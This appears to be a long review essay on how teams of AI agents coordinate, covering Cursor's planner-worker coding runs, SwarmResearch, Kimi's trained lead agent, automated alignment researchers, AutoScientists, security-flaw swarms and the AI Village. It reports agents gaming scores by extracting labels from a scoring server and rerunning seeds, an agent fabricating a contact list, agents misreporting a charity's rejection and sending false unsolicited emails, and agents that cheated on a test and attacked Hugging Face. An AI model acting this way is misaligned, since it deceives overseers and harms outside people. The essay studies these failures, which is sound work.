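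The lead agent had to wait for a whole batch of subagents to finish and couldn't redirect them while they worked. Anthropic also considered most coding unsuitable for such systems, because it has fewer parts that agents can work on separately. But by early 2026, planner agents at another company were directing hundreds of coding agents and revising their plans as individual reports arrived.

### Cursor's planners and workers

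Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had agents build a web browser from scratch. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents worked for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Lin's longer account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, explains the designs Cursor tried.

At first, Cursor's agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that no two agents could claim the same task. But agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty agents did only as much work as one to three would have. Cursor then removed the locks and rejected a change if the file had been updated since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still tended to make small, safe changes, and none took on the difficult parts.

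Cursor next separated the roles. A planner set out the work, an executor assigned it to workers, and a judge decided after each round whether to continue. This solved many of the problems, but every round lasted as long as its slowest worker. Cursor then combined planning and execution in one agent that ran continuously. That agent had too many duties, and it sometimes stopped launching workers, did the work itself or declared the project finished too early.

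In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can hand part of the goal to a subplanner, which can divide its part again. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the code and sends the planner a note with its results, concerns and departures from the plan. The planner can act on each note without waiting for the other workers. Including concerns as well as results makes a decisive detail less likely to get lost.

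Cursor removed an agent that checked and merged all changes, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Cursor also stopped requiring every saved change, or commit, to be free of errors. Under that rule, one typo could halt the project while many agents tried to fix it at once. Allowing some errors kept the work moving, and the number of errors stayed small and steady, but the code needed a final round of repairs before release.

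The system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour, which measures its activity but not the browser's quality. Cursor never intended the browser for outside use, and the first version's architecture couldn't support a full browser, which Lin blames on the initial instructions. Unclear instructions do more harm in a run this large because so many agents follow them. For example, agents told to implement web specifications spent their time on features that few websites use.

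Cursor's experience is good evidence against coordinating twenty peers through one locked file, but weaker evidence against using peers in general. Lin gives no quality scores for the different designs or comparison at equal cost, and the instructions changed along with the structure. The coordination was mostly led, since Cursor assigned the roles, although Lin suggests that the final structure is emergent because nobody trained the models to work this way. The agents did decide when to create subplanners and how to divide the work.

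### SwarmResearch

Many optimisation problems, unlike a browser, have no obvious parts for a planner to divide them into. In *SwarmResearch*, Virk, Edds and colleagues (2026) instead use a lead agent to keep a search from settling on one approach. They found that a long-running coding agent tends to commit to an approach early and then spend hours on small changes to it. They suggest two causes. The agent's history fills up with refinements of that approach, which makes a fresh start less likely. The agent also keeps only one version of the program and undoes any change that lowers the score, so it discards ideas that would have needed more work to improve the score.

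The lead agent, called the Shepherd, gives every search agent its own branch, a separate version of the code. The Shepherd chooses which earlier program the agent starts from, can add a little background to its prompt, and decides whether it will be an explorer or an optimiser. Explorers start with an empty history and try something new, while optimisers inherit an earlier agent's history and refine its program. Search agents see the work their branch builds on, plus whatever the Shepherd passes on. The Shepherd receives a summary from every agent.

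The Shepherd isn't allowed to tell agents which idea to try. For example, it may write that the leading programs give good answers but break some of the problem's constraints, but it may not propose an algorithm. Virk and colleagues added this rule because the Shepherd could get stuck on one approach just as a single agent does. With minimal prompting, Claude Opus 4.6 kept a few approaches open at first, then moved all the search agents to the best one and told them what to do.

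The researchers tested SwarmResearch on 15 tasks, five each from mathematics, computer systems and programming contests. They compared it with CORAL, in which four peers share notes and results through common files, and EvoX, which repeatedly asks a model to improve selected programs. SwarmResearch and CORAL each had $50 per task. EvoX ran for 100 iterations, which cost $23.50 on average. All three used Claude Opus 4.6.

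SwarmResearch scored higher than CORAL on ten tasks, the same on two and lower on three. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as ten to three would occur about 9% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. Some differences were also tiny, and each system ran only once per task. Virk and colleagues say SwarmResearch matched or beat both alternatives on 13 tasks, but they count one very narrow loss as a match.

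On a typical task, SwarmResearch's agents changed 3.2 times as many lines of code per attempt as CORAL's, which suggests they did try bigger changes. This wasn't always an advantage. On a contest problem about stacking boxes, CORAL scored 2,618 by refining a strong approach, while SwarmResearch scored 1,992. The best human score was 3,451.

Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the lead. Virk and colleagues limited the Shepherd to choosing which program each new agent would start from, and gave it 60 attempts to distribute. They compared it with fixed arrangements that also used 60 attempts, such as 5 agents working for 12 rounds or 20 agents for 3. Agents in the fixed arrangements could see each other's earlier work and switch to a better program. The table compares the Shepherd with the best of five fixed arrangements on each task, averaged over three runs.

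| Task | Better score | Best fixed arrangement (agents × rounds) | Its score | Score with the Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation | Lower | 5 × 12 | 1.4649 | 1.4652 |
| Signal processing | Higher | 15 × 4 | 0.6369 | 0.6787 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 20 × 3 | 2.244 | 2.294 |
| Cloudcast | Lower | 10 × 6 | 714.3 | 672.3 |
| Transaction scheduling | Higher | 20 × 3 | 3,775 | 4,049 |

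The Shepherd did better on four tasks and almost as well on the fifth. It could try many approaches first, then spend longer on the promising ones, whereas a fixed arrangement had a preset number of agents and rounds. But agents under the Shepherd saw less of each other's work, which might have helped by itself, as it did in Bakker's swarms. The Shepherd also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, because the search agents' model, MiniMax-M2.5, struggled with the job. The researchers didn't test separate branches and empty histories one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

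In a longer run, SwarmResearch spent 11 hours making a language model generate text faster. The best program was 4.58 times as fast as ordinary generation on 100 held-out tasks, compared with 2.26 times for CORAL and 1.80 times for a single agent running Karpathy's loop, each after about 12 hours. Accuracy fell from 65.8% to 60.6%. The most effective change, processing several texts at once, came from the 23rd search agent to finish. That agent had started again from the original program after others had spent a long time refining different approaches.

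The Shepherd is supposed to make this possible, although existing software already processes texts this way. The comparison also favours SwarmResearch because it had spent another 11 hours analysing the problem beforehand. Its more original ideas did badly. One agent reported that a new sampling method had made generation faster and explained why, but when the researchers collected more data, the results did not support the explanation. A lead agent that reads only summaries could easily have believed it.

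### Training a lead agent

Anthropic, Cursor, and Virk and colleagues all relied heavily on prompts to teach their agents to delegate. Epoch AI argued in August 2025 that developers would stop writing rules like Anthropic's and instead train models to decide how many subagents to start and how to divide the work. People had similarly added "let's think step by step" to their prompts until training made models reason without it.

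Moonshot did this with the model it describes in *Kimi K2.5* (2026). It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Only the lead agent learned. The subagents were fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, because a right or wrong final answer doesn't show which subagents did good work. The lead's reward had three parts:

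r = λ₁ × r(parallel) + λ₂ × r(finish) + r(performance).

The performance reward depends on the quality of the final result. Used alone, it can lead to what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the lead does everything itself instead of learning to delegate. The parallel reward prevents this by rewarding the lead for starting subagents. But the lead could then earn this reward by starting subagents needlessly, so the finish reward depends on subagents completing their subtasks.

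Suppose each part ranges from 0 to 1 and both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, start at 0.2. A lead that works alone and fails gets 0. If it starts many subagents that never finish, it gets up to 0.2, and if they all finish but the final answer is wrong, it gets up to 0.4. This encourages the lead to practise delegating before it is good at it. Moonshot gradually reduced both weights to zero, so eventually only the result counted.

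The training tasks were hard for a single agent to finish within the step limit, but the prompts didn't tell the lead to delegate. Moonshot applied the limit to the critical path, so extra subagents helped only if they shortened the longest job. This doesn't fully prevent needless delegation, because a pointless subagent adds nothing to the critical path if it finishes before the slowest subagent.

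*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, found no company in its sample other than Moonshot that had publicly described training a lead agent with reinforcement learning. Moonshot still uses the method. According to Kimi's *Agent Swarm* page, the current system can direct up to 300 subagents, compared with 100 for K2.5.

Wu and colleagues argue that fixed subagents can't adapt to the lead, so they train both together. This brings back the problem of deciding which agent deserves credit, since a subagent may submit a misleading report that the lead corrects, or find useful evidence that the lead ignores. So during training, another model rates each report as helpful, neutral or harmful. A subagent isn't penalised for a helpful report when the team fails, or rewarded for a harmful one when the team succeeds. Subagents with neutral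 reports share the team's result.

This method raised accuracy on BrowseComp by 2.49 percentage points and shortened the critical path by 24.5% compared with giving every agent the same credit. The researchers didn't reward speed, so the path may have been shorter because more reliable reports reduced the need for extra searches.

These results support Epoch AI's prediction that models can learn to delegate, but prompts still matter, and someone still has to specify what the group should achieve. Lin concluded that prompts mattered more to Cursor's system than either the models or the software around them. The Shepherd needed a written rule against prescribing ideas, and even the agents that Wu and colleagues trained had separate instructions for each role.

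### More tokens or better leadership

Groups with a lead agent usually use more tokens than a single agent, so their better results may have little to do with leadership. Moonshot reported that K2.5 scored 78.4% on BrowseComp as a swarm and 60.6% as a single agent, a difference of 17.8 percentage points. But the single agent scored 74.9% when it could clear its history as its context window filled up, which reduces the difference to 3.5 points. Much of the swarm's advantage may therefore have come from having room for more work. This comparison still doesn't control for token use, and each subagent could take up to 100 steps, according to Kimi's announcement of the model.

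Giving one agent more tokens isn't always a realistic alternative, however, since the single agents that Wang and colleagues tested barely improved between six and twelve hours. This supports using several agents, but they don't necessarily need a lead.

To measure the effect of a leader, researchers have to compare led and leaderless groups on the same budget. Virk and colleagues did this by giving both kinds of group 60 attempts. The Shepherd increased output tokens by only 7.7%, so extra tokens are unlikely to explain most of its advantage. The benefit may not extend to other tasks, since Kim and colleagues found that whether teams with a lead beat a single agent depended heavily on the task.

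Virk and colleagues didn't test an agent working alone with the same $50 per task. Repeated tests of one would help separate the benefits of leadership from those of using several agents, but they would be expensive. Running SwarmResearch, CORAL and EvoX once on all 15 tasks cost about $1,700, so five repetitions would cost about $8,500 before adding the lone agent.

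## Long research runs by peers who share their findings

A long run can also work without a lead agent. Peers read each other's posts and decide what to try next. Someone still has to build the forum, write the prompts and choose how to score the results, and these choices can provide much of the coordination that would otherwise come from a lead agent.

### Nine agents on one research problem

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents an open problem from AI safety. The aim is to train a strong model on labels from a small, weak model so that the strong model outperforms the weak one, even though the weak model makes mistakes. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. On the main task, each label marks one of two chatbot answers as better.

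The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score).

The "best possible score" is what the strong model reaches when it learns from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment. It could post findings to a forum, upload code to a shared store and send predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR. Within five days the agents worked a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. In the example above, these scores would mean 79.4% for the agents and 64.6%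 for the researchers.

The comparison doesn't show how much the agents gained from working together. The researchers were adjusting existing methods and probably tested far fewer ideas. Wen and colleagues don't report results for a single agent with the same 800 hours, or for nine agents without a forum.

### Assigned and unassigned starting points

The researchers gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting direction. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), they suggested that one agent use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and that another give some training examples more weight than others. A second team of nine received no directions. It progressed more slowly and finished with a lower score, though still almost three times the researchers' 0.23.

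To track how varied the agents' ideas were, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort them into eleven families of methods and calculated the entropy across the agents at each step. The team with assigned directions stayed spread across the families, while the other team soon converged on a few, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

Herding could explain this, since the agents could read each other's posts. But copies of one model may also prefer the same ideas from the start. In a separate trial, Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas before the run began, when there were no results to copy, and many of these also clustered around self-training. So at least part of the collapse probably came from preferences the copies already shared.

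So the designers chose the first division of labour, which seems to have mattered a good deal, but they left most later decisions to the agents. In earlier trials, a fixed workflow of proposing ideas, planning, coding and testing gave worse results than no workflow, because it led agents to run full experiments before checking an idea on a small scale.

Giving each agent a copy of every finding in its own sandbox, where it could come across results it wouldn't have known to search for, worked better than having it search a remote database. Bakker's swarms converged early when every agent had access to everything, but different starting directions may have offset that risk here. Wen and colleagues regard the lessons from these trials as preliminary, and the main comparison of starting points involved only one team of each kind.

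### Gaming and transfer

The agents found several ways to raise the PGR without solving the problem. On a mathematics dataset, one noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On a coding dataset, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off the results. Some trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the model that scored highest by chance and used it to train the next generation.

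Agents also extracted correct labels from the scoring server. An agent would submit its predictions twice, changing its answer to a single test question, and see which version scored higher. It repeated this for the five questions it was least sure about. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the cap was about ten across hundreds of hours, because agents rationed their attempts under looser limits.

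Anthropic disqualified the gaming it detected, but the agents could still check their progress against the test data as often as they liked, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The methods' results on other data are better evidence. Wen and colleagues tested two methods from the chat task, allowing changes only to their settings. The better one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the researchers' coding result. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on coding.

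Wen and colleagues tried one method at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, and it improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full account identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97, but it does show that a large gain on two small models may not carry over to production scale.

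### The follow-up with Claude Opus 4.8

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five Opus 4.8 agents ten further problems. Each problem was a fault in a small language model, such as sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) or deception. The agents devised training methods to reduce the fault. Each attempt allowed about 30 minutes of training, and each run lasted up to 48 hours.

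For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. If a method closes 50%, 50% and 4% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 35% but the geometric mean is 22%. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. These methods also raised scores on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

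For seven of the ten faults, the agents' best method beat every idea from 28 human researchers. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea but couldn't revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

The designers supplied much more structure this time. Four other agents first surveyed the literature. In every attempt, an agent then chose a method, described it in a short paper, submitted the code to a monitor for approval, trained the model and posted the result to a forum with a leaderboard. Agents also handed over a trained model instead of predictions, so they could no longer extract labels by changing one answer at a time. A later check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard.

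Chen and colleagues also tested the forum's effect. A team working on sycophancy closed 17.1% of the gap without the forum and leaderboard, compared with 23.3% for the full system. But each condition ran only once, and a team that had the literature survey but no internet access closed 29.4%, about six points more than the full system. Losing internet access is unlikely to have helped that much, so the forum's apparent six-point benefit could also be chance.

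The results on variety differ from those in April. On jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests, some teams started with five different human ideas and others with one shared idea. The teams with five ideas began with more variety (1.9 bits of entropy compared with 1.5) but lost that advantage within about 20 attempts. By the second half of the runs, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, and those without any human idea finished highest. Chen and colleagues ran each arrangement seven times, so this comparison is more reliable than the one in April.

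Variety may matter less when a good method is already known. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' attempts used one published technique, and the agents made progress by refining it. In April, the best published method had recovered less than a quarter of the gap, so agents that settled early on a familiar idea had more to lose. The starting points also differed. An agent given a vague direction has to develop its own idea, whereas an agent given a complete proposal can compare it with the leaderboard and drop it. In the August runs, agents switched methods on two problems when another approach proved better, so convergence didn't always leave them stuck.

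### AutoScientists

In *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) built a system whose agents also form teams and change them during a run. It normally has nine agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three analysts propose experiments, and six experiment agents carry them out.

A run starts with a discussion. Each agent reads the task, the best program so far and the forum, then suggests research directions, ranks them and criticises other agents' suggestions. When a majority votes to end the discussion, one analyst writes a list of teams, each with its own direction. In one run on training a small language model, the agents formed teams for the model's architecture, the training schedule and the optimiser.

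Each team works through a queue of proposed experiments. Other agents can criticise a proposal before anyone uses computing time on it. An experiment agent then claims a proposal, applies the change to the best program, trains it and posts the result, even if the experiment failed. Teams also keep a list of dead ends. An analyst who wants to return to one has to explain what would be different this time. If a team stops making progress, for example after ten experiments without an improvement, the agents reopen the discussion and can merge, split or close teams.

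Because every agent builds on the same best program, one lucky score could mislead them all. AutoScientists therefore estimates σ, the typical variation between runs of identical code. It immediately accepts an improvement larger than 2σ, but a smaller one has to beat the best program again with a different random seed.

This rule reduces false improvements but doesn't eliminate them. If the noise follows a bell curve and the best program's recorded score is its true average, a useless change has a 2.3% chance of beating that score by more than 2σ and a 47.7% chance of beating it by less. Half of the smaller gains would also pass the second run, so about 26% of useless changes would be accepted, compared with 50% without the rule. The real figure is probably lower, because luck usually inflates the best program's recorded score, which makes it harder to beat.

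Gao and colleagues' system falls between led and emergent coordination, although they call the agents self-organising. The agents choose the directions, teams and experiments, but the designers fixed the two roles, the order in which agents act and the voting rule. The designers also specified that the alphabetically last analyst in the discussion writes the list of teams. Analysts must make two proposals per turn in different directions, and at least one must be bold unless they publicly justify an exception.

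### AutoScientists compared with a single agent

The main comparison is with Autoresearch, Karpathy's single-agent loop. Both systems had the same computing budget for experiments, but AutoScientists used more tokens.

BioML-Bench has 24 biomedical machine-learning tasks and ranks each result against human submissions. AutoScientists reached the 74th percentile on average, and Autoresearch the 66th. Nine drug-discovery tasks account for about 83% of the total difference, while the two systems tied on protein engineering. AutoScientists' discussion prompts also listed general modelling approaches, so its agents didn't have to come up with all the initial variety in their approaches themselves.

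Karpathy built his loop for the language-model task. The score is validation bits per byte, a measure of prediction error, so lower is better. From a starting score of 0.998, AutoScientists needed 34 experiments to reach about 0.978, and Autoresearch needed 65. Both systems then continued from a program that AutoScientists had already improved to 0.9777. AutoScientists accepted 7 improvements in 93 experiments and reached 0.9730, while Autoresearch found none in 100. One of the seven was only a more accurate measurement of the starting program. Still, the total gain was almost seven times the variation between seeds, which Gao and colleagues estimate at 0.0007, so luck is unlikely to explain all of it.

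The advantage from the original starting point is less certain. After 50 experiments, AutoScientists scored 0.9777 and Autoresearch scored 0.9790. Gao and colleagues ran AutoScientists three times, with final scores of 0.9777, 0.9795 and 0.9780. The second run finished slightly behind Autoresearch's single agent, despite using 64 experiments.

The protein results provide a better test of whether a discovery carries over to other data. ProteinGym measures how well a model predicts the effects of mutations. The agents started from Kermut, the best existing method, and used data on a single protein interaction to raise the correlation between predicted and measured effects from 0.747 to 0.840. Gao and colleagues then applied the improved method unchanged to all 217 datasets in the benchmark, and the average correlation rose from 0.657 to 0.700. A single agent also found much of the improvement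 on the original dataset, averaging 0.809 over three runs compared with 0.838 for AutoScientists. Gao and colleagues don't report how the single agent's method would have done on the other 216 datasets.

### Removing parts of the system

Gao and colleagues also removed parts of AutoScientists one at a time. In the "no comments" version, agents couldn't criticise each other's proposals or results. In the "fixed teams" version, the designers chose the teams in advance. Independent agents shared nothing. Higher is better on the first three tasks.

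| Task | Full system | No analysts | No comments | Fixed teams | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting heart risks of drugs (hERG) | 0.867 | 0.738 | 0.819 | 0.807 | 0.853 |
| Communication between cells | 0.924 | 0.858 | 0.908 | 0.628 | 0.435 |
| Drug binding to blood proteins | 0.873 | 0.813 | 0.714 | 0.811 | 0.784 |
| Language-model training (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9817 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 | 0.9833 |

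The full system did best on every task, but no single part mattered most on all of them. Sharing made a large difference on the task about communication between cells and very little on the one about heart risks, where independent agents did better than all three partly reduced systems. Each version ran only once per task, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

On the language-model task, Gao and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of changing teams during the run. A version that started with the same teams and hypotheses as the full system but couldn't reorganise reached 0.9794, compared with 0.9777 for the full system. They interpret the difference as a benefit of reorganisation because it is more than twice the variation between seeds. However, repeated runs of the full system differed by just as much, so the benefit is uncertain.

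Results with different numbers of agents raise further doubts about the role of teams. On the same task, one analyst and one experiment agent reached 0.9777, the same as the usual nine agents. Two agents can hardly be organised into teams, so this result may be mostly due to the shared records, the rules for proposals or the separation of roles. On a protein-prediction task without a starting method, performance fell steadily from 0.874 with two agents to 0.506 with fourteen, but on a heart-risk task, nine agents did best. Larger groups can still save time if they have enough processors to run their experiments in parallel.

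### Forty-five agents looking for security flaws

Agents that search for software flaws depend much less on each other's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to examine. The agents had to review each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. Anthropic also ran independent agents for comparison, each assigned to a section of the code.

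With Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (9.9 per million), and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million (3.2 per million). The swarm therefore looks three times as efficient.

However, Anthropic had confined the independent agents to the core directories, while about half of the flaws the swarm found were elsewhere. Flaws in those other areas may be easier to find, or fewer people may have checked there. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw when counting only flaws in the core directories. By the rounded totals, the swarm still found somewhat more of these, about 4.9 per million tokens compared with 3.2, even though its token count includes tokens spent outside those directories. But a difference of this size between single runs is weak evidence that talking to each other made the agents more efficient.

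The swarm's main advantage may have been its freedom to choose where to look. Independent agents could have the same freedom, although without a forum they might all choose the same places. A fairer test would let both groups search anywhere, with the forum as the only difference between them.

Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the swarm missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. Running both methods may therefore be more useful than choosing one. The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many flaws the core directories contain. If the swarm found the same share of all flaws there as it did of those 21 (57%), its roughly 133 finds imply a total of about 233. This assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. If both groups tended to find the easy ones, the true number is higher.

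The designers supplied the forum, the peer review and the arbiter, but didn't divide the labour among the agents. Although their prompts were identical, the agents began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw and built their own tools. This is reasonably good evidence of emergent specialisation, but it doesn't show that specialisation increased the number of flaws found. The choice of model clearly mattered, since a swarm running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

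### Sixteen agents and a shared obstacle

Work can also become easier or harder to divide partway through a project. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 Opus 4.6 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. They wrote 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000.

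Carlini's agents had no lead agent and no forum. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file with the task's name to the shared repository. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software rejected the second claim, and that agent had to choose another task. Cursor's twenty agents had held each other up by locking a single file that listed every task. With a separate file for each task, Carlini's agents could claim different tasks without waiting for one another.

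At first the work was easy to divide. The compiler failed hundreds of separate tests, so each agent could fix a different one. Once it passed 99% of them, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. Then they moved on to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which was effectively one huge task. All sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes, so they were no more useful than a single agent.

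Carlini solved this by writing a new test that used GCC, an established compiler, for most of the kernel. Suppose the kernel had 1,000 files. The test might compile a random 900 with GCC and 100 with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug wasn't in those 100 files. If it failed, the agent could switch half of the 100 to GCC and test again. Repeating this would isolate a single faulty file in about seven steps. Each agent could start with different files, so the agents found different bugs and could work in parallel again. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were combined, and finding these required another technique.

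The agents coordinated well enough while the tests divided the work, but when the tests no longer did, a person had to find a new way to divide it. Carlini also assigned special roles, such as removing duplicate code, improving the compiler's speed and maintaining the documentation. Near the end, new features often broke existing ones, so he added automatic checks on every change. The finished compiler could build Linux for three types of processor, though on one of them it needed GCC for one startup step. The code it produced was less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Without a comparable run by one agent, it isn't clear how much of this required a team.

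### Months of group work in the AI Village

The AI Village has much looser goals. AI Digest, the research group that runs it, gives agents from several companies their own computers, internet access and a shared group chat, then sets them a goal such as raising money for charity. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reviews 16 goals that 19 models pursued between April and December 2025, each for 20 to 80 hours. Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that by 2026 the village had 27 agents running eight hours a day.

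Sharing information sometimes helped. In a competition to win as many computer games as possible, agents announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and raised their scores. When AI Digest repeated the competition without this sharing, agents stuck with whichever game they had started. This simple comparison suggests that the messages caused the switching.

The same openness spread mistakes. While organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. The other agents believed it, and the group lost more than eight hours. AI Digest eventually removed o3 from the village after it repeatedly spread false information.

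The agents' memories made such errors harder to correct. After 40 actions, an agent has to decide what to add to its memory file, and it summarises the file when it gets too long. Kozobarich found that conclusions tended to survive while doubts and reasons disappeared. In one project, the agents built a tool to help people check their eligibility for benefits. The charity Heifer International sent a polite rejection, which the agents recorded as evidence that the tool was useful. They later told other organisations that Heifer was using it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

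Keeping more records didn't prevent this. The agents wrote guides and lists of lessons, but rarely consulted them and later rediscovered the same lessons. AutoScientists partly avoids this problem by making agents consult the shared records before they propose an experiment. In the village, agents mostly decide for themselves whether to look anything up.

Agents could also encourage each other to do too much. AI Digest once gave them a tool for asking people to do physical tasks and invited them to suggest uses for it. One agent proposed a global artwork that could be seen from a satellite, and another scaled this down to a scavenger hunt. The agents praised and extended each other's suggestions, and within five minutes they had planned time capsules around the world, environmental sensors and activities across 24 time zones. No single addition was absurd, but nobody asked whether the whole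 project was still possible.

AI Digest coordinates its agents less than the designers of the other runs do. It doesn't assign roles or divide the work, but it chooses most of the goals, reminds idle agents to continue and steps in when something goes wrong. For example, it told agents not to send unsolicited messages after they had tried to email about 300 people and organisations, mostly with false claims. Tekofsky reports that in a few trials, one agent pursuing a village goal alone was typically about as effective as the whole group. Months of visible interaction are therefore poor evidence that teamwork helps, although these trials don't show that groups are useless for such goals, because the village mixes strong and weak models and has no controlled comparisons.

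It is also hard to tell which habits the agents learned from one another. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 joined in the last days of the 2026 fundraiser, flooded message boards for agents with posts and then waited. AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* suggests Kimi may have picked up the group's bad habits. It might also have behaved this way without the group's influence, given the same goal and the same difficulty reaching human donors.

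## Agents that organised without being asked

In the runs described so far, designers or operators gave the agents somewhere to exchange findings. In two cases from 2026, agents that OpenAI had intended to work alone found such a place themselves and began to coordinate. In the second case, the agents cheated on a test and attacked an outside company, Hugging Face. Neither case was an experiment, so they are better evidence of how coordination starts and spreads than of how much it achieves.

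### The wiki and its visitors

Between 24 May and 22 June 2026, AI agents made thousands of edits to DseWiki, a German programming wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and to a few similar sites. Most of the agents that De Marzo and colleagues later studied were taking a timed test of five or six rounds. In each round, an agent looked up a number on a public statistics website, then typically waited 10 to 90 minutes for a variation of the same question. An agent that had reached the fourth question would post the earlier questions and its answers so that an agent still on the second could prepare.

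Four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, recovered the deleted pages and published the record in September. SiliconANGLE reports that they counted roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki under more than 3,700 names, and that about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service. Roughly half of the names referred to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI now calls the episode the "wiki incident".

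De Marzo and colleagues analysed published data containing 13,661 edits by agents under 3,099 names. They concentrated on the 1,201 names that agents had used at least once to write on a page about a test task. The others included 753 used by agents that spent one evening posting links to a government dataset and had no timed questions to answer. The conclusions were the same when all the names were included.

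A typical name was active for two hours, about the length of one test, and the agent using it remembered nothing afterwards. One set of agents could therefore pass things on to the next only through the pages, which usually stayed up for about two weeks before a moderator deleted them.

The agents shared answers readily on the wiki but never organised it for later agents. They could have built an index but didn't. The only general listing showed the latest edits, newest first, so an agent could find a page only by seeing it there, following a link or guessing its name. When the agents' activity ended, the wiki had 3,769 pages but only 1,022 links between them, and 88% of the pages had no link leading to them.

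### How newcomers chose a page, a name and a wording

Each newcomer had to decide where to write, what to call itself and how to word its message. De Marzo and colleagues found that, for all three choices, agents picked each option roughly in proportion to how often it appeared in what they could see.

For their first edit on a task page, 403 agents opened a new page and 798 added to an existing one. When agents chose among existing pages, a page that accounted for a fifth of the last 100 edits attracted about a fifth of the choices. The fitted slope was 0.87, where 1 would mean that agents chose pages in exact proportion to each page's share of recent edits.

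Recent edits, which made a page visible, did more to attract newcomers than the number of authors the page already had. Pages with many recent edits have usually had many authors too, so De Marzo and colleagues compared pages that were similar on one measure and differed on the other. Among pages with similar numbers of past authors, a page with ten recent edits was about eight times as likely to attract a newcomer as a page with one. Among pages with similar numbers of recent edits, having a few past authors roughly doubled a page's chances, but having more, up to fifty, made no further difference.

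A simple simulation reproduced the pattern. Simulated agents created a new page 26% of the time and otherwise picked a line at random from the last 100 edits. Of the simulated pages, 8.4% attracted at least ten names, compared with 9.7% on the real wiki. But the simulation doesn't account for what the pages are about. Agents with the same task arrived at about the same time and needed the same pages, so a page could fill the list of recent edits because it was useful to many of them. Copying could therefore have produced the pattern, but the simulation doesn't show that agents ignored the content.

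Agents built their names from pieces, as in "OpenAIResearchHelperMay08". The 1,201 names contain 4,128 pieces in total, but only 256 different ones. If two in ten of the last thirty names included "Scout", about two in ten newcomers used it as well. The popular pieces changed within days, from "Watcher" on 17 June to "Scout" on 20 June. The last thirty names predicted a new name much better than the thirty before them (coefficients of 0.83 and 0.19), and the names of agents that had written on the newcomer's first page predicted it better than the names in the general list of edits (0.64 and 0.37).

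In a second simulation, agents copied 93% of the pieces from recent names and invented the rest. It produced 252 different pieces, close to the real 256, but De Marzo and colleagues had chosen the 7% rate of invention partly to match that number. The simulation also reproduced how often the real agents used the rarer pieces, which is better evidence. Some pieces, such as "OECD", may have come from the agents' tasks instead of from other names.

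The researchers also studied wording, using 17 pairs of competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round, or "1,234" and "1234". They fitted the rule they had used for the two training scripts, proportional copying with an allowance for habit. Habit accounted for about 9% of choices between terms coined on the wiki, 23% between near-synonyms and 28% between typographic forms. Agents therefore chose between new terms almost entirely by copying, while habit limited how much a page could influence their use of capitals and commas.

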